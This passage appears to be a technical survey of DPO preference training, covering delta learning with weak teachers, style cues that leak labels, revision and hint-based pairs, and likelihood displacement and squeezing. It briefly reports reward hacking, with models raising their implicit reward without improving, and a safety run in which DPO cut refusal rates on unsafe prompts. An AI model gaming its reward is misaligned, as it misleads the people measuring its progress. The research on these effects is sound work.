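Fine-tuning on examples with three headings moved the model towards three. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two pushed it to 81, with almost every word a heading. The loss rewards having more headings than the alternative. Because the margin contains no target of three, the loss keeps rewarding additional headings long after the model has passed the number in both examples. The same mechanism would presumably exaggerate any other consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses, including ones that nobody noticed in the data.

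The next experiment used real differences in quality. For 50,000 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced the chosen response by always picking the most likely token, and a related 3-billion-parameter model produced the rejected one. The chosen responses were therefore no better than what the 8B model could already produce. DPO raised that model's average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered it to 62.7 and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain of 0.4 points is small, but the result with reversed labels suggests that it depends on which response is labelled as chosen.

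At full scale the gains were much larger. Geng and colleagues kept the Tülu 3 prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but changed which models generated the responses and removed the judge. Qwen 2.5 3B generated every chosen response, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. Before DPO, Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks and Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.5, so there was hardly anything to gain by imitation. DPO raised the Tülu model's average to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with the original Tülu 3 pairs. Even when the chosen responses came from the 1.5B model and the rejected ones from the 0.5B model, the average rose to 59.3, although the 1.5B model itself scores only 45.8.

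About a third of the 6.2-point gain comes from the judged benchmark AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. Style may explain some of that rise. But the model also improved on two benchmarks whose answers can be checked, from 31.2 to 42.6 on MATH and from 76.0 to 83.4 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, so it learned more than style.

Labelling responses by model size is noisy, since the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. GPT-4o agreed with these labels on 80.5% of the pairs. When GPT-4o relabelled the same pairs, the trained model averaged 62.9, so correcting the noise brought no overall benefit.

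Geng and colleagues also trained on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. The model being trained got worse in two pairings, where the 72-billion model's responses were chosen over those of the 32-billion or the 14-billion model. In these two cases, the rejected responses were much better than the trained model's own, and training made both the chosen and the rejected responses less probable.

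### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues show how this can work in a simple classifier, logistic regression, in which a model with weights $\theta$ gives an input $x$ the label 1 if $\theta \cdot x \geq 0$ and 0 otherwise. Each input is $d$ random numbers from a normal distribution, and the weights $\theta^*$ always give the correct label. A model's error rate depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$, and equals $\arccos(\alpha)/\pi$, where $\alpha$ is the cosine of that angle.

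Suppose a student has a cosine of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. Two teachers have cosines of 0.5 and 0.3, so they are right 67% and 60% of the time. For each input, the better teacher supplies the chosen label $y_c$ and the worse one the rejected label $y_r$. A training step moves the student's weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x) = \big(y_c - \sigma(\theta \cdot x)\big)x - \big(y_r - \sigma(\theta \cdot x)\big)x = (y_c - y_r)\,x.$$

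The student's own prediction cancels. Inputs on which the teachers agree have no effect, even if both are wrong. Averaged over all inputs, the step is proportional to

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is 0.2 here. It is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, even if both are bad.

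The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors and is at right angles to $\theta^*$. Whether the student improves at first depends on the sign of

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, s,$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the student's cosine and $s$ measures how far the errors in $v$ line up with the student's own. In the example the first term is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student improves as long as $s$ is below 0.09. If the errors have nothing to do with each other, $s$ is typically about 0.008 in 10,000 dimensions, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles.

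Training also has to stop in time, because after very many steps the student's weights would point along $v$. If the two teachers' errors are unrelated, the cosine between $v$ and $\theta^*$ is 0.15, and the student would be right 55% of the time, less often than either teacher.

The proof covers a linear classifier, and its reassuring result depends on errors being unrelated. Language models are trained on much of the same web text, so their errors are likely to overlap. A difference in habits between two teachers is also part of $v$ in every comparison they supply, so collecting more pairs does not remove it.

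### Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE

In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, whose preference training relied on delta learning. Its Think models write out long reasoning before they answer. After supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples, further fine-tuning on reasoning from Qwen3-32B made the model worse. The developers concluded that it had learned nearly all it could by imitation. They then built preference pairs with responses from Qwen3-32B as chosen and far worse responses from Qwen3-0.6B as rejected.

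| Benchmark | 32B before DPO | 32B after | 7B before DPO | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 57.6 | 62.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 67.8 | 75.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 57.9 | 60.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (judged responses) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 74.9 | 74.8 |
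| IFEval (obeying precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 77.9 | 75.9 |

The gains in mathematics and programming are large for models that had stopped improving by imitation. Repeated evaluations of one model typically vary by about 0.3 points on LiveCodeBench and 0.9 points on IFEval, which checks instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Noise therefore does not explain the gain on LiveCodeBench or the loss on IFEval. The developers repaired the loss in the next stage, reinforcement learning, which also improved models more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

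The same data initially harmed a different kind of network. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe training a mixture-of-experts model that has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.8 billion for each token. In most layers, a router sends each token to 6 of 64 small subnetworks, called experts. During training, a load-balancing mechanism adjusts the router to spread tokens more evenly across the experts.

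DPO on about 150,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs left a mixture-of-experts model less accurate than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. The same recipe didn't make a dense model less accurate. Liu and colleagues suspected that the drop came from load balancing, which they had configured for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. DPO changed the top-ranked expert for 54% of tokens with balancing on and 5% with it off. With balancing off, DPO also raised the average over 12 benchmarks from 71.6 to 72.7.

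So a fall in accuracy after DPO doesn't prove that the pairs are bad. But IFEval fell here too, from 81.5 to 77.1. It has now fallen in three models, one with a very different architecture, which suggests that something in the pairs caused the drop.

### Style cues that give away the label

When two models write all the pairs, one always writes the chosen response, so anything typical of that model predicts the label, even if it is unrelated to quality. Curci and colleagues worked out how well a single feature can predict the label.

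Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as bullet points. Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen responses that have it and $p_r$ the share of rejected ones. Now guess the label of each pair from this feature alone: pick the response with bullet points as the chosen one, and toss a coin if both or neither have them. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has bullet points, and $b$ the share in which only the rejected one does. The guess is right in all of the first group, in none of the second, and in half of the remainder:

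$$\text{accuracy} = a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a - b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b).$$

Pairs in which both responses have bullet points add equally to $p_c$ and $p_r$, so $a - b = p_c - p_r$. If bullet points are more common in the rejected responses, the guesser should pick the response without them, which reverses the sign. In general, therefore,

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

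Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. To check this, assume that the two models decide independently. Only the chosen response has bullet points in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of pairs. In 34% the two responses match, and the coin is right half the time. That makes 63% + 17% = 80%. (Curci and colleagues assume independence in their proof, but the result holds without it.)

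Someone who never reads the content can thus label four pairs in five correctly, and could do better by combining several features. A model trained with DPO can learn the same shortcut. Once a difference in formatting has produced a margin of 3, the weight on the pair is down to 0.05, so the model learns little from the difference in content.

With many generators, a model that often uses bullet points is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so $p_c$ and $p_r$ move closer together. They become equal only if bullet points are unrelated to what the judge rewards. Even when the two rates are equal overall, bullet points can still predict which response was chosen within a subject. If the chosen model uses bullet points in 90% of its advice and 30% of its mathematics, and the rejected model has these rates reversed, the feature predicts nothing across an evenly mixed dataset. Within each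 subject it is 80% accurate, and a language model can easily tell advice from mathematics.

Real pairs contain strong cues of this kind. In the judged dataset that Curci and colleagues used as a baseline, the chosen response was the longer one 55% of the time. The share was 82% when Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, and 87% for two Gemma 2 models. It was below 50% for pairs of OLMo 2 models, but their chosen and rejected responses could be distinguished by formatting. On GSM8K problems, a classifier given only 11 formatting features, such as bold text and numbered lists, ranked a chosen response above a rejected one 83% of the time for one OLMo 2 pairing and 100% of the time for another pair of models.

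### Do the cues explain the results?

Curci and colleagues took the prompts from the OLMo 2 preference data and had five pairs of models write new responses. Both models in a pair came from the same family, and the larger model's response was always the chosen one. They then trained OLMo2-1B-SFT separately on the original data and on each of the five new datasets. The original data, which used many generators and a judge, raised the model's average score over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the new datasets lowered it by an average of 0.14 points.

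The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of generators, because the original data also used a judge. For four other models, Curci and colleagues therefore added a dataset made with nine generators and no judge. They sorted the generators into three tiers by benchmark scores and always marked the response from the higher tier as chosen.

| Model trained | Single pairs (average) | Nine generators, no judge | Many generators and a judge |
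|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using more generators closed at most a little over a third of the gap, and none of it for Mistral-7B. This may understate the benefit of variety, since six of the nine generators still supplied only chosen or only rejected responses. Even so, most of the original data's advantage must come from something else, and the judge is the obvious candidate. A judge can pick the best of several responses to each prompt, whereas a fixed rule always uses the designated model's response.

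The evidence that models exploit the cues is indirect. During training, reward accuracy was about 27% higher on single pairs than on judged ones, without a matching gain on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues read this as reward hacking, in which the model raises its implicit reward without getting better at the task. But a wide gap in quality also makes the responses in a pair easier to tell apart. They did not test for exploitation directly by removing the cues from the data and retraining, which they consider impractical for such a varied dataset.

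The new study's results are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Geng and colleagues also used prompts from the OLMo 2 preference data, and responses from a single pair of generators raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for judged data. The new study's five pairings included Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, which had worked well for Olmo 3, but it raised OLMo2-1B by only 0.67 points.

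Scale is one difference, since Olmo 3's models have 7 and 32 billion parameters, but it can't fully explain the results. Curci and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, and the results ranged from a gain of 0.76 points to a loss of 2.99. Olmo 3's developers found that judged pairs and delta pairs complement each other, but mixing in judged pairs can't explain the success of the Think models, because every pair for those models contrasts the same two Qwen3 models.

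The content of the responses is a more promising explanation. Olmo 3's pairs contain long chains of reasoning, in which a model with 0.6 billion parameters has many chances to go wrong. Curci and colleagues switched this reasoning off when they generated their responses, which left the two models' responses less room to differ in content, so formatting may have mattered more.

The strength of the rejected responses may also matter. Three of the five pairings lowered OLMo2-1B's average, and in all three the rejected responses came from a model stronger than OLMo2-1B-SFT. This resembles the harm that Geng and colleagues saw when the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses were chosen over those of the 32-billion-parameter one. But the pattern doesn't hold for Qwen2-1.5B, which gained most from pairings that were bad for OLMo2-1B. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.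 Until one does, a developer who can afford several generators and a judge has good reason to use them, at least for small models that don't write out their reasoning.

### A revision over its own draft

Another way to limit irrelevant differences is to make the two responses nearly the same. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues do this with CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions). The model to be trained writes a draft, which becomes the rejected response. A stronger model then improves the draft while changing as little as possible, and its revision becomes the chosen response. In one of their examples, the first model writes that two of the five restaurants in a table are in Paris. The stronger model corrects this to three and keeps the outline of the answer.

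To test the method, they built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was the model to be trained, and GPT-4 Turbo was the reviser and, where new responses needed one, the judge:

- **CLAIR** pairs Llama's draft with GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it.
- **On-policy judge** pairs two responses from Llama, and GPT-4 Turbo picks the winner.
- **Off-policy judge** uses responses from other models, with the verdicts already in UltraFeedback.
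- **Stronger preferred** pairs Llama's response with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch.

They measured similarity in two ways. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct tokens two responses share, divided by the number that appear in either. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other. If each word counts as a token, "You arrive at 16:15" and "You arrive at 16:05" have a Jaccard similarity of 60% (three of five tokens) and a Levenshtein distance of 1.

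The main test was MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, in its June and August 2024 versions. The table gives plain DPO's best improvement at any of 18 checkpoints.

| Dataset | Jaccard similarity | Levenshtein distance | Best DPO gain, June | Best DPO gain, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +5.05 |
| On-policy judge | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +5.20 |
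| Off-policy judge | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +4.30 |
| Stronger preferred | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 | −3.10 |

The comparison between CLAIR and "stronger preferred" is the most informative. In both, Llama wrote the rejected response and GPT-4 Turbo produced the chosen one. The model improved when GPT-4 Turbo made small edits to Llama's response, but got worse when GPT-4 Turbo wrote freely. Yet supervised fine-tuning on those free responses brought gains of up to 2.45 and 5.05 points. They were therefore useful to imitate but harmful in a comparison, the reverse of what Geng and colleagues had found for their chosen responses. In the "stronger preferred" data, too, one model wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones, so the failure fits the argument about style cues.

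CLAIR's main result is a gain of 7.65 points on the June version of the test, which closes 45% of the gap between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4 Turbo. This required a different loss from DPO, a version of APO that explicitly raises the probability of the chosen response. With plain DPO, the revisions did worse than judged pairs of the model's own responses on both versions of the test and on AlpacaEval 2. The case for minimal edits therefore depends on the loss. Very similar responses also carry a risk, because lowering the probability of the rejected one can lower the probability of the chosen one too.

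A revision pair teaches the model to give the revised answer straight away, not to revise a draft. In the earlier train example, the draft $y_1$ gives 16:05 and the revision $y_2$ gives 16:15. The loss compares $\pi(y_2 \mid x)$ with $\pi(y_1 \mid x)$, where $x$ is the question alone, so the model learns to answer 16:15 directly. Because the prompt doesn't include the draft, the loss doesn't contain $\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)$, the probability of making the correction. Training the model to revise would require a prompt that includes the draft, with a good revision chosen over a bad one.

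### Learning to do without a hint

More recent methods let the model write the better response itself, with some help, and then train it to manage without. Zhao and Li (2025), in *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)*, apply this to vision-language models, which answer questions about images and often describe things that aren't there. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question about an image.
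2. A teacher such as GPT-4V compares the answer with a reference answer and writes a short hint about the error, for example to look again at the colour of an object.
3. The same model answers again with the hint in its prompt.
4. The second answer becomes the chosen response and the first the rejected one, and the preference loss scores both as if the hint had never been there.

An additional loss term pulls the model's unaided answers towards the ones it gives with the hint, and another keeps the reference answers probable.

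Zhao and Li describe the pairs as fully on-policy because one model writes both responses, but the chosen response is on-policy only for the prompt with the hint. Given the question alone, the model might hardly ever write it. This makes the pair informative, but it also brings back some of the mismatch that on-policy data should avoid.

With 4,000 training examples, the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's responses containing a hallucination on the AMBER benchmark fell from 34.7% to 10.5%. Without hints it fell to 14.5%, so the hints contributed about four percentage points and the rest of the procedure produced most of the improvement. All of these experiments used vision-language models, so the benefit may differ for text alone.

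*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses neither a teacher nor a reference answer. One language model, the Proposer, writes a question and a hint. A second, the Generator, answers once without the hint and once with it. The answer with the hint becomes the chosen response and the other becomes the rejected one, and no judge checks that the chosen response is better. DPO then trains the Generator to produce answers like the chosen one from the question alone.

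The Proposer's own training rewards it for hints that make the Generator's unaided answer $a$ look less likely. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the measure is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\Big].$$

If a hint has no effect on the answer's probability, $\delta$ is zero. A value of 0.05, typical of the pairs Huang and colleagues kept, means that the hint lowers the probability of each token by about 5% on average. They rewarded the Proposer for a high $\delta$ but trained the Generator only on the lower half of the resulting pairs. They argue that a very high value often means the hint revealed the answer or moved the response too far from what the Generator would normally write. The choice made little difference. After one round with Qwen3-8B-Base, the average score was 34.96 with the lower half and 34.65 with all the pairs.

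The method's weak point is that its labels can be wrong. A misleading hint can also make the original answer look unlikely, and $\delta$ measures the size of the change but not whether it was an improvement. The gains so far are modest. Two rounds raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 33.95 to 35.43 and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 42.77 to 43.90. The largest improvement was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 7.2% to 12.4%, even though mathematics made up less than a tenth of its training pairs.

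## Why the chosen response can become less likely during training

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. In the worked example, the chosen response's log probability went from −40 to −42. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Over a dataset, the average log probability of the chosen responses falls along with the preference loss.

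The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so when the chosen response becomes less likely, other responses must become more likely. The rejected response usually becomes less likely too, in which case the probability moves to responses outside the pair. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

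### One prompt and one token

Earlier papers attributed the chosen response's falling probability to complications of real training runs, such as models with too little capacity, many examples pulling in different directions, long responses, or the SFT stage beforehand. Razin and colleagues built an experiment with almost none of these. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. After a short round of SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens, and repeated this with ten different prompts.

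| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability, before and at its lowest | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
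| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The largest fall in probability in the table was harmless. Llama-3-8B almost stopped writing "Yes", but instead wrote it in lower case or with a space in front, using different tokens with the same meaning. The probability of Gemma-2B's "No" fell by much less, but some of it went to the opposite answer. So the size of the fall doesn't reliably show how harmful it is. In all the harmful cases, the chosen and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing.

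The results were similar without the SFT stage and with IPO in place of DPO. So none of the earlier explanations can fully account for displacement, although any of them may make it worse in a real run.

### Why the opposite answer can gain

The explanation lies in how a language model turns its internal state into probabilities. After reading the text so far, the network produces a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, $u_z$. The model scores each token by the inner product $u_z \cdot h$ (multiply matching entries and add them up), and the softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities:

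$$\pi(z \mid x) = \frac{\exp(u_z \cdot h)}{\sum_{z'} \exp(u_{z'} \cdot h)}.$$

For a pair of single tokens, the denominator cancels from the gap that DPO widens:

$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = (u_w - u_l)\cdot h.$$

Moving $h$ in the direction $u_w - u_l$ widens this gap fastest. This changes the logit of every token $z$ in proportion to $u_z \cdot (u_w - u_l)$. The logits increase most for tokens whose vectors align with $u_w - u_l$, and these tokens need not resemble the chosen one.

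Suppose that token vectors had only two entries, one for how negative a word is and one for how ordinary it is. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (2, 0) and "Yes" (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), which points away from negation because "Never" is more negative than "No". The inner products with this direction are 0 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 2 for "Yes". If the probabilities start at 85%, 5% and 10%, moving $h$ by half of the difference vector lowers "No" to 75% and "Never" to 2%, and raises "Yes" to 24%. After three such moves, "Yes" is at 70%. The ratio of the probability of "No" to that of "Never" has grown with each move, as the loss requires.

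The example leaves out that training also changes the token vectors, which directly makes "No" more likely and "Never" less likely. Whether "No" becomes less likely overall depends on which effect is larger, and Razin and colleagues prove that the outcome gets worse as $u_w$ and $u_l$ align more closely.

### Similarity between whole responses

For longer responses, it helps to start from the weights. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log probabilities, that is, the directions in which the weights would have to move to make each response more likely. A DPO step moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the log probability of the chosen response therefore changes in proportion to

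$$g_w \cdot (g_w - g_l) = \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l.$$

The first term raises the probability of the chosen response. The second term is the side effect of making the rejected response less likely, and it is large when both responses depend on the weights in similar ways. If the second term is larger than the first, the chosen response becomes less likely.

Calculating full gradients for every pair is expensive. Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper measure of the same form, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Add up the model's hidden vectors at all positions of the chosen response to get $H_w$, and do the same for the rejected response to get $H_l$. Then

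$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

If $H_w$ is (2, 1) and $H_l$ is (3, 1), the score is 7 − 5 = 2. If $H_l$ is (−1, 3) instead, the score is 1 − 5 = −4. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, which predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen one. The score depends on the model as well as the text, and calculating it takes only one pass over the dataset.

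To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by CHES for each of three models. They took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. The results followed the ranking exactly. Chosen responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups, and their likelihood fell further as the group's score rose.

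Edit distance, the obvious alternative, did not predict displacement. Two responses can differ by a few words and still have quite different hidden vectors, so minimal-edit pairs are not necessarily a problem. Raw CHES scores, however, depend on length, because hidden vectors nearly always have positive inner products and a longer rejected response adds more of these positive terms. Discarding pairs with high raw scores would leave mostly pairs with longer chosen responses and teach the model to write more, so the filter in the next experiment uses length-corrected scores.

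### A safety run that made a model less safe

Razin and colleagues then looked at a case in which displacement would matter. They wanted to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. The procedure followed the original DPO recipe:

1. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse, and set aside 15% for testing.
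2. The model to be trained wrote two responses to each prompt.
3. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal beat a non-refusal. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model picked the winner.
4. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety does not explain the drop.

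This happened because the models already refused most of the time, so both responses in the pair were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of one refusal in favour of another, much like training a model to prefer "No" to "Never". Probability moved from refusals in general to answers that complied.

Razin and colleagues compared several remedies and had the most success keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, which raised refusal rates above their starting point. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again. Adding an SFT term, which rewards the model for raising the probability of the chosen response, prevented the fall but increased refusals less than filtering did.

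Discarding 95% of the data helped. Most of the discarded pairs contained two refusals or two non-refusals, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. For this task, a developer could probably get much of the benefit without CHES by keeping only pairs that contrast a refusal with an answer. CHES should be more useful when nobody knows in advance which distinction matters.

The filter also has to use the right kind of similarity. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) discarded pairs whose two responses had nearly the same log probability under the reference model. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose slightly for two models and fell slightly for two others. Their own method, ComPO, instead uses these pairs to test many small random changes to the output layer. It checks which changes make the chosen response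 more likely and the rejected one less likely, then moves the weights in a direction estimated from those changes. This raised the win rate above plain DPO's for all four models, for example from 32.6% to 35.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But on Arena-Hard, another judged benchmark, Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 14.4% to 10.5%.

In safety training, a fall in the probability of the chosen responses can also accompany more refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, applied DPO to base models from eight families after basic instruction tuning, using a public dataset of safety preferences. On Gemma-2, the chosen responses became much less likely, as in the earlier experiment. Yet across the families, DPO made models very resistant to harmful requests and too ready to refuse harmless ones. The two results don't conflict, because the datasets and starting models differ, but they show that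 a fall in the probability of the chosen responses does little to predict which behaviour will replace them.

### Controlling the two pushes separately

If the overlap between the gradients makes the chosen response less likely, giving more weight to raising its probability should prevent this. DPO always gives equal weight to raising the chosen response's probability and lowering the rejected one's. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out which other weightings would make the rejected response less likely without doing the same to the chosen one.

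Suppose the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, so that $g_w \cdot g_l$ is 1.6. A DPO step changes the chosen log probability in proportion to 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the rejected one in proportion to 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. Both fall. If the push on the chosen response is twice as strong as the push on the rejected one, the changes become 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 and 3.2 − 4 = −0.8. Here any ratio between 1.6 and 2.5 gives the desired result. In general, writing $\rho$ for the cosine, the ratio has to lie between

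$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}.$$

The closer $\rho$ is to 1, the narrower this range becomes, so very similar responses are hard to separate. Reward calibration sets the ratio to $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$ to keep it near the middle of the range. It adds little computation because it estimates these lengths from the last layer and averages them over recent steps.

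Calibration seems to help more when plain DPO fails than when it works. On Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4, but the uncalibrated model had broken down, scoring 22.7 on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25. SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference model and averages log probabilities over tokens, reached 36.4 without calibration. On Qwen2.5-7B, where plain DPO worked normally, calibration raised the average only from 44.8 to 45.3.

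### The squeezing effect

Chosen responses also lose probability when the rejected responses look nothing like them, so similarity cannot be the only cause. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a mechanism called the squeezing effect, which depends instead on how unlikely the rejected response already is.

When gradient descent makes one of several options less likely, it lowers that option's logit in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the option's probability. It raises the logit of each other option in proportion to that other option's probability, so the most likely of the others gets the largest increase. The table shows the result of one large step, with a step size of 1, for four options that start at 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%.

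| Option pushed down | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| D | 70.8% | 20.8% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| B | 79.5% | 8.6% | 8.0% | 3.8% |
| A | 45.4% | 36.2% | 12.5% | 5.9% |

When the step pushes down D, which was already unlikely, A gains 10.8 points, but D had only 3.7 to lose. The other 7 points come from B and C, even though neither was rejected. When the step pushes down B, most of A's gain comes from B itself. When it pushes down A, every other option gains. So a good response in the position of B or C loses the most probability when the rejected response was one the model would hardly ever have written.

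DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen response, which complicates this. At the first token where the two responses differ, both pushes act on the same set of probabilities, and their effects on every token other than those two cancel. Later tokens follow different text in the two responses, so the effects no longer cancel directly, and shared weights carry them from one context to the other. Ren and Sutherland prove the effect only for simple classifiers and rely on experiments for language models.

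Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs and tracked many kinds of response, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected ones. All of these became less likely during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen response. The log probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The model was putting much more probability on its top token, whether or not that token was a good one. They suggest that this is why models sometimes start to repeat phrases after long preference training.

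This account also explains an advantage of on-policy pairs. A rejected response that the model wrote itself is rarely very unlikely, so lowering its probability causes less squeezing. But this account cannot explain the refusal experiment, where the model had written both responses, so at least two mechanisms must be able to make the chosen response less likely.

Ren and Sutherland propose fine-tuning the model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely, so it is safer for DPO to lower their probability. Before DPO, the resulting model is slightly worse, with a win rate of 47% against a model fine-tuned on the chosen responses alone. After four rounds of identical DPO on both models, its win rate was 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six rounds, the figures had fallen to 67% and 54%.

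Later papers propose different causes. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports squeezing in vision-language models when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one that the model already separates well from the chosen response. DPO gives such a pair little weight, but often still enough to push down the rejected response. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where errors from the downward push grow fastest. It proposes using an existing optimiser that steers training towards flatter regions.

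### Adding what the loss leaves out

A more direct approach is to penalise the fall itself. DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model:

$$m' = m - \beta\lambda \max\!\big(0,\ \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big).$$

In the worked example, where the chosen response's log-probability fell by 2 and the margin was 2.0, setting $\lambda$ to 5 would cut the margin to 1.0 and raise the loss from 0.127 to 0.313. A policy that kept the chosen response's log-probability at −40 and still reached a margin of 2.0 would incur no penalty. Pal and colleagues attributed the fall to pairs with a small edit distance. Razin and colleagues later found that edit distance predicts the fall poorly, but the penalty doesn't depend on that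 explanation.

An SFT term keeps rewarding a higher probability for the chosen response even when that probability has not fallen, so it also trains the model to imitate the response. This is a drawback for delta learning, where the chosen responses may be no better than the model's own and fine-tuning on them lowered benchmark scores.

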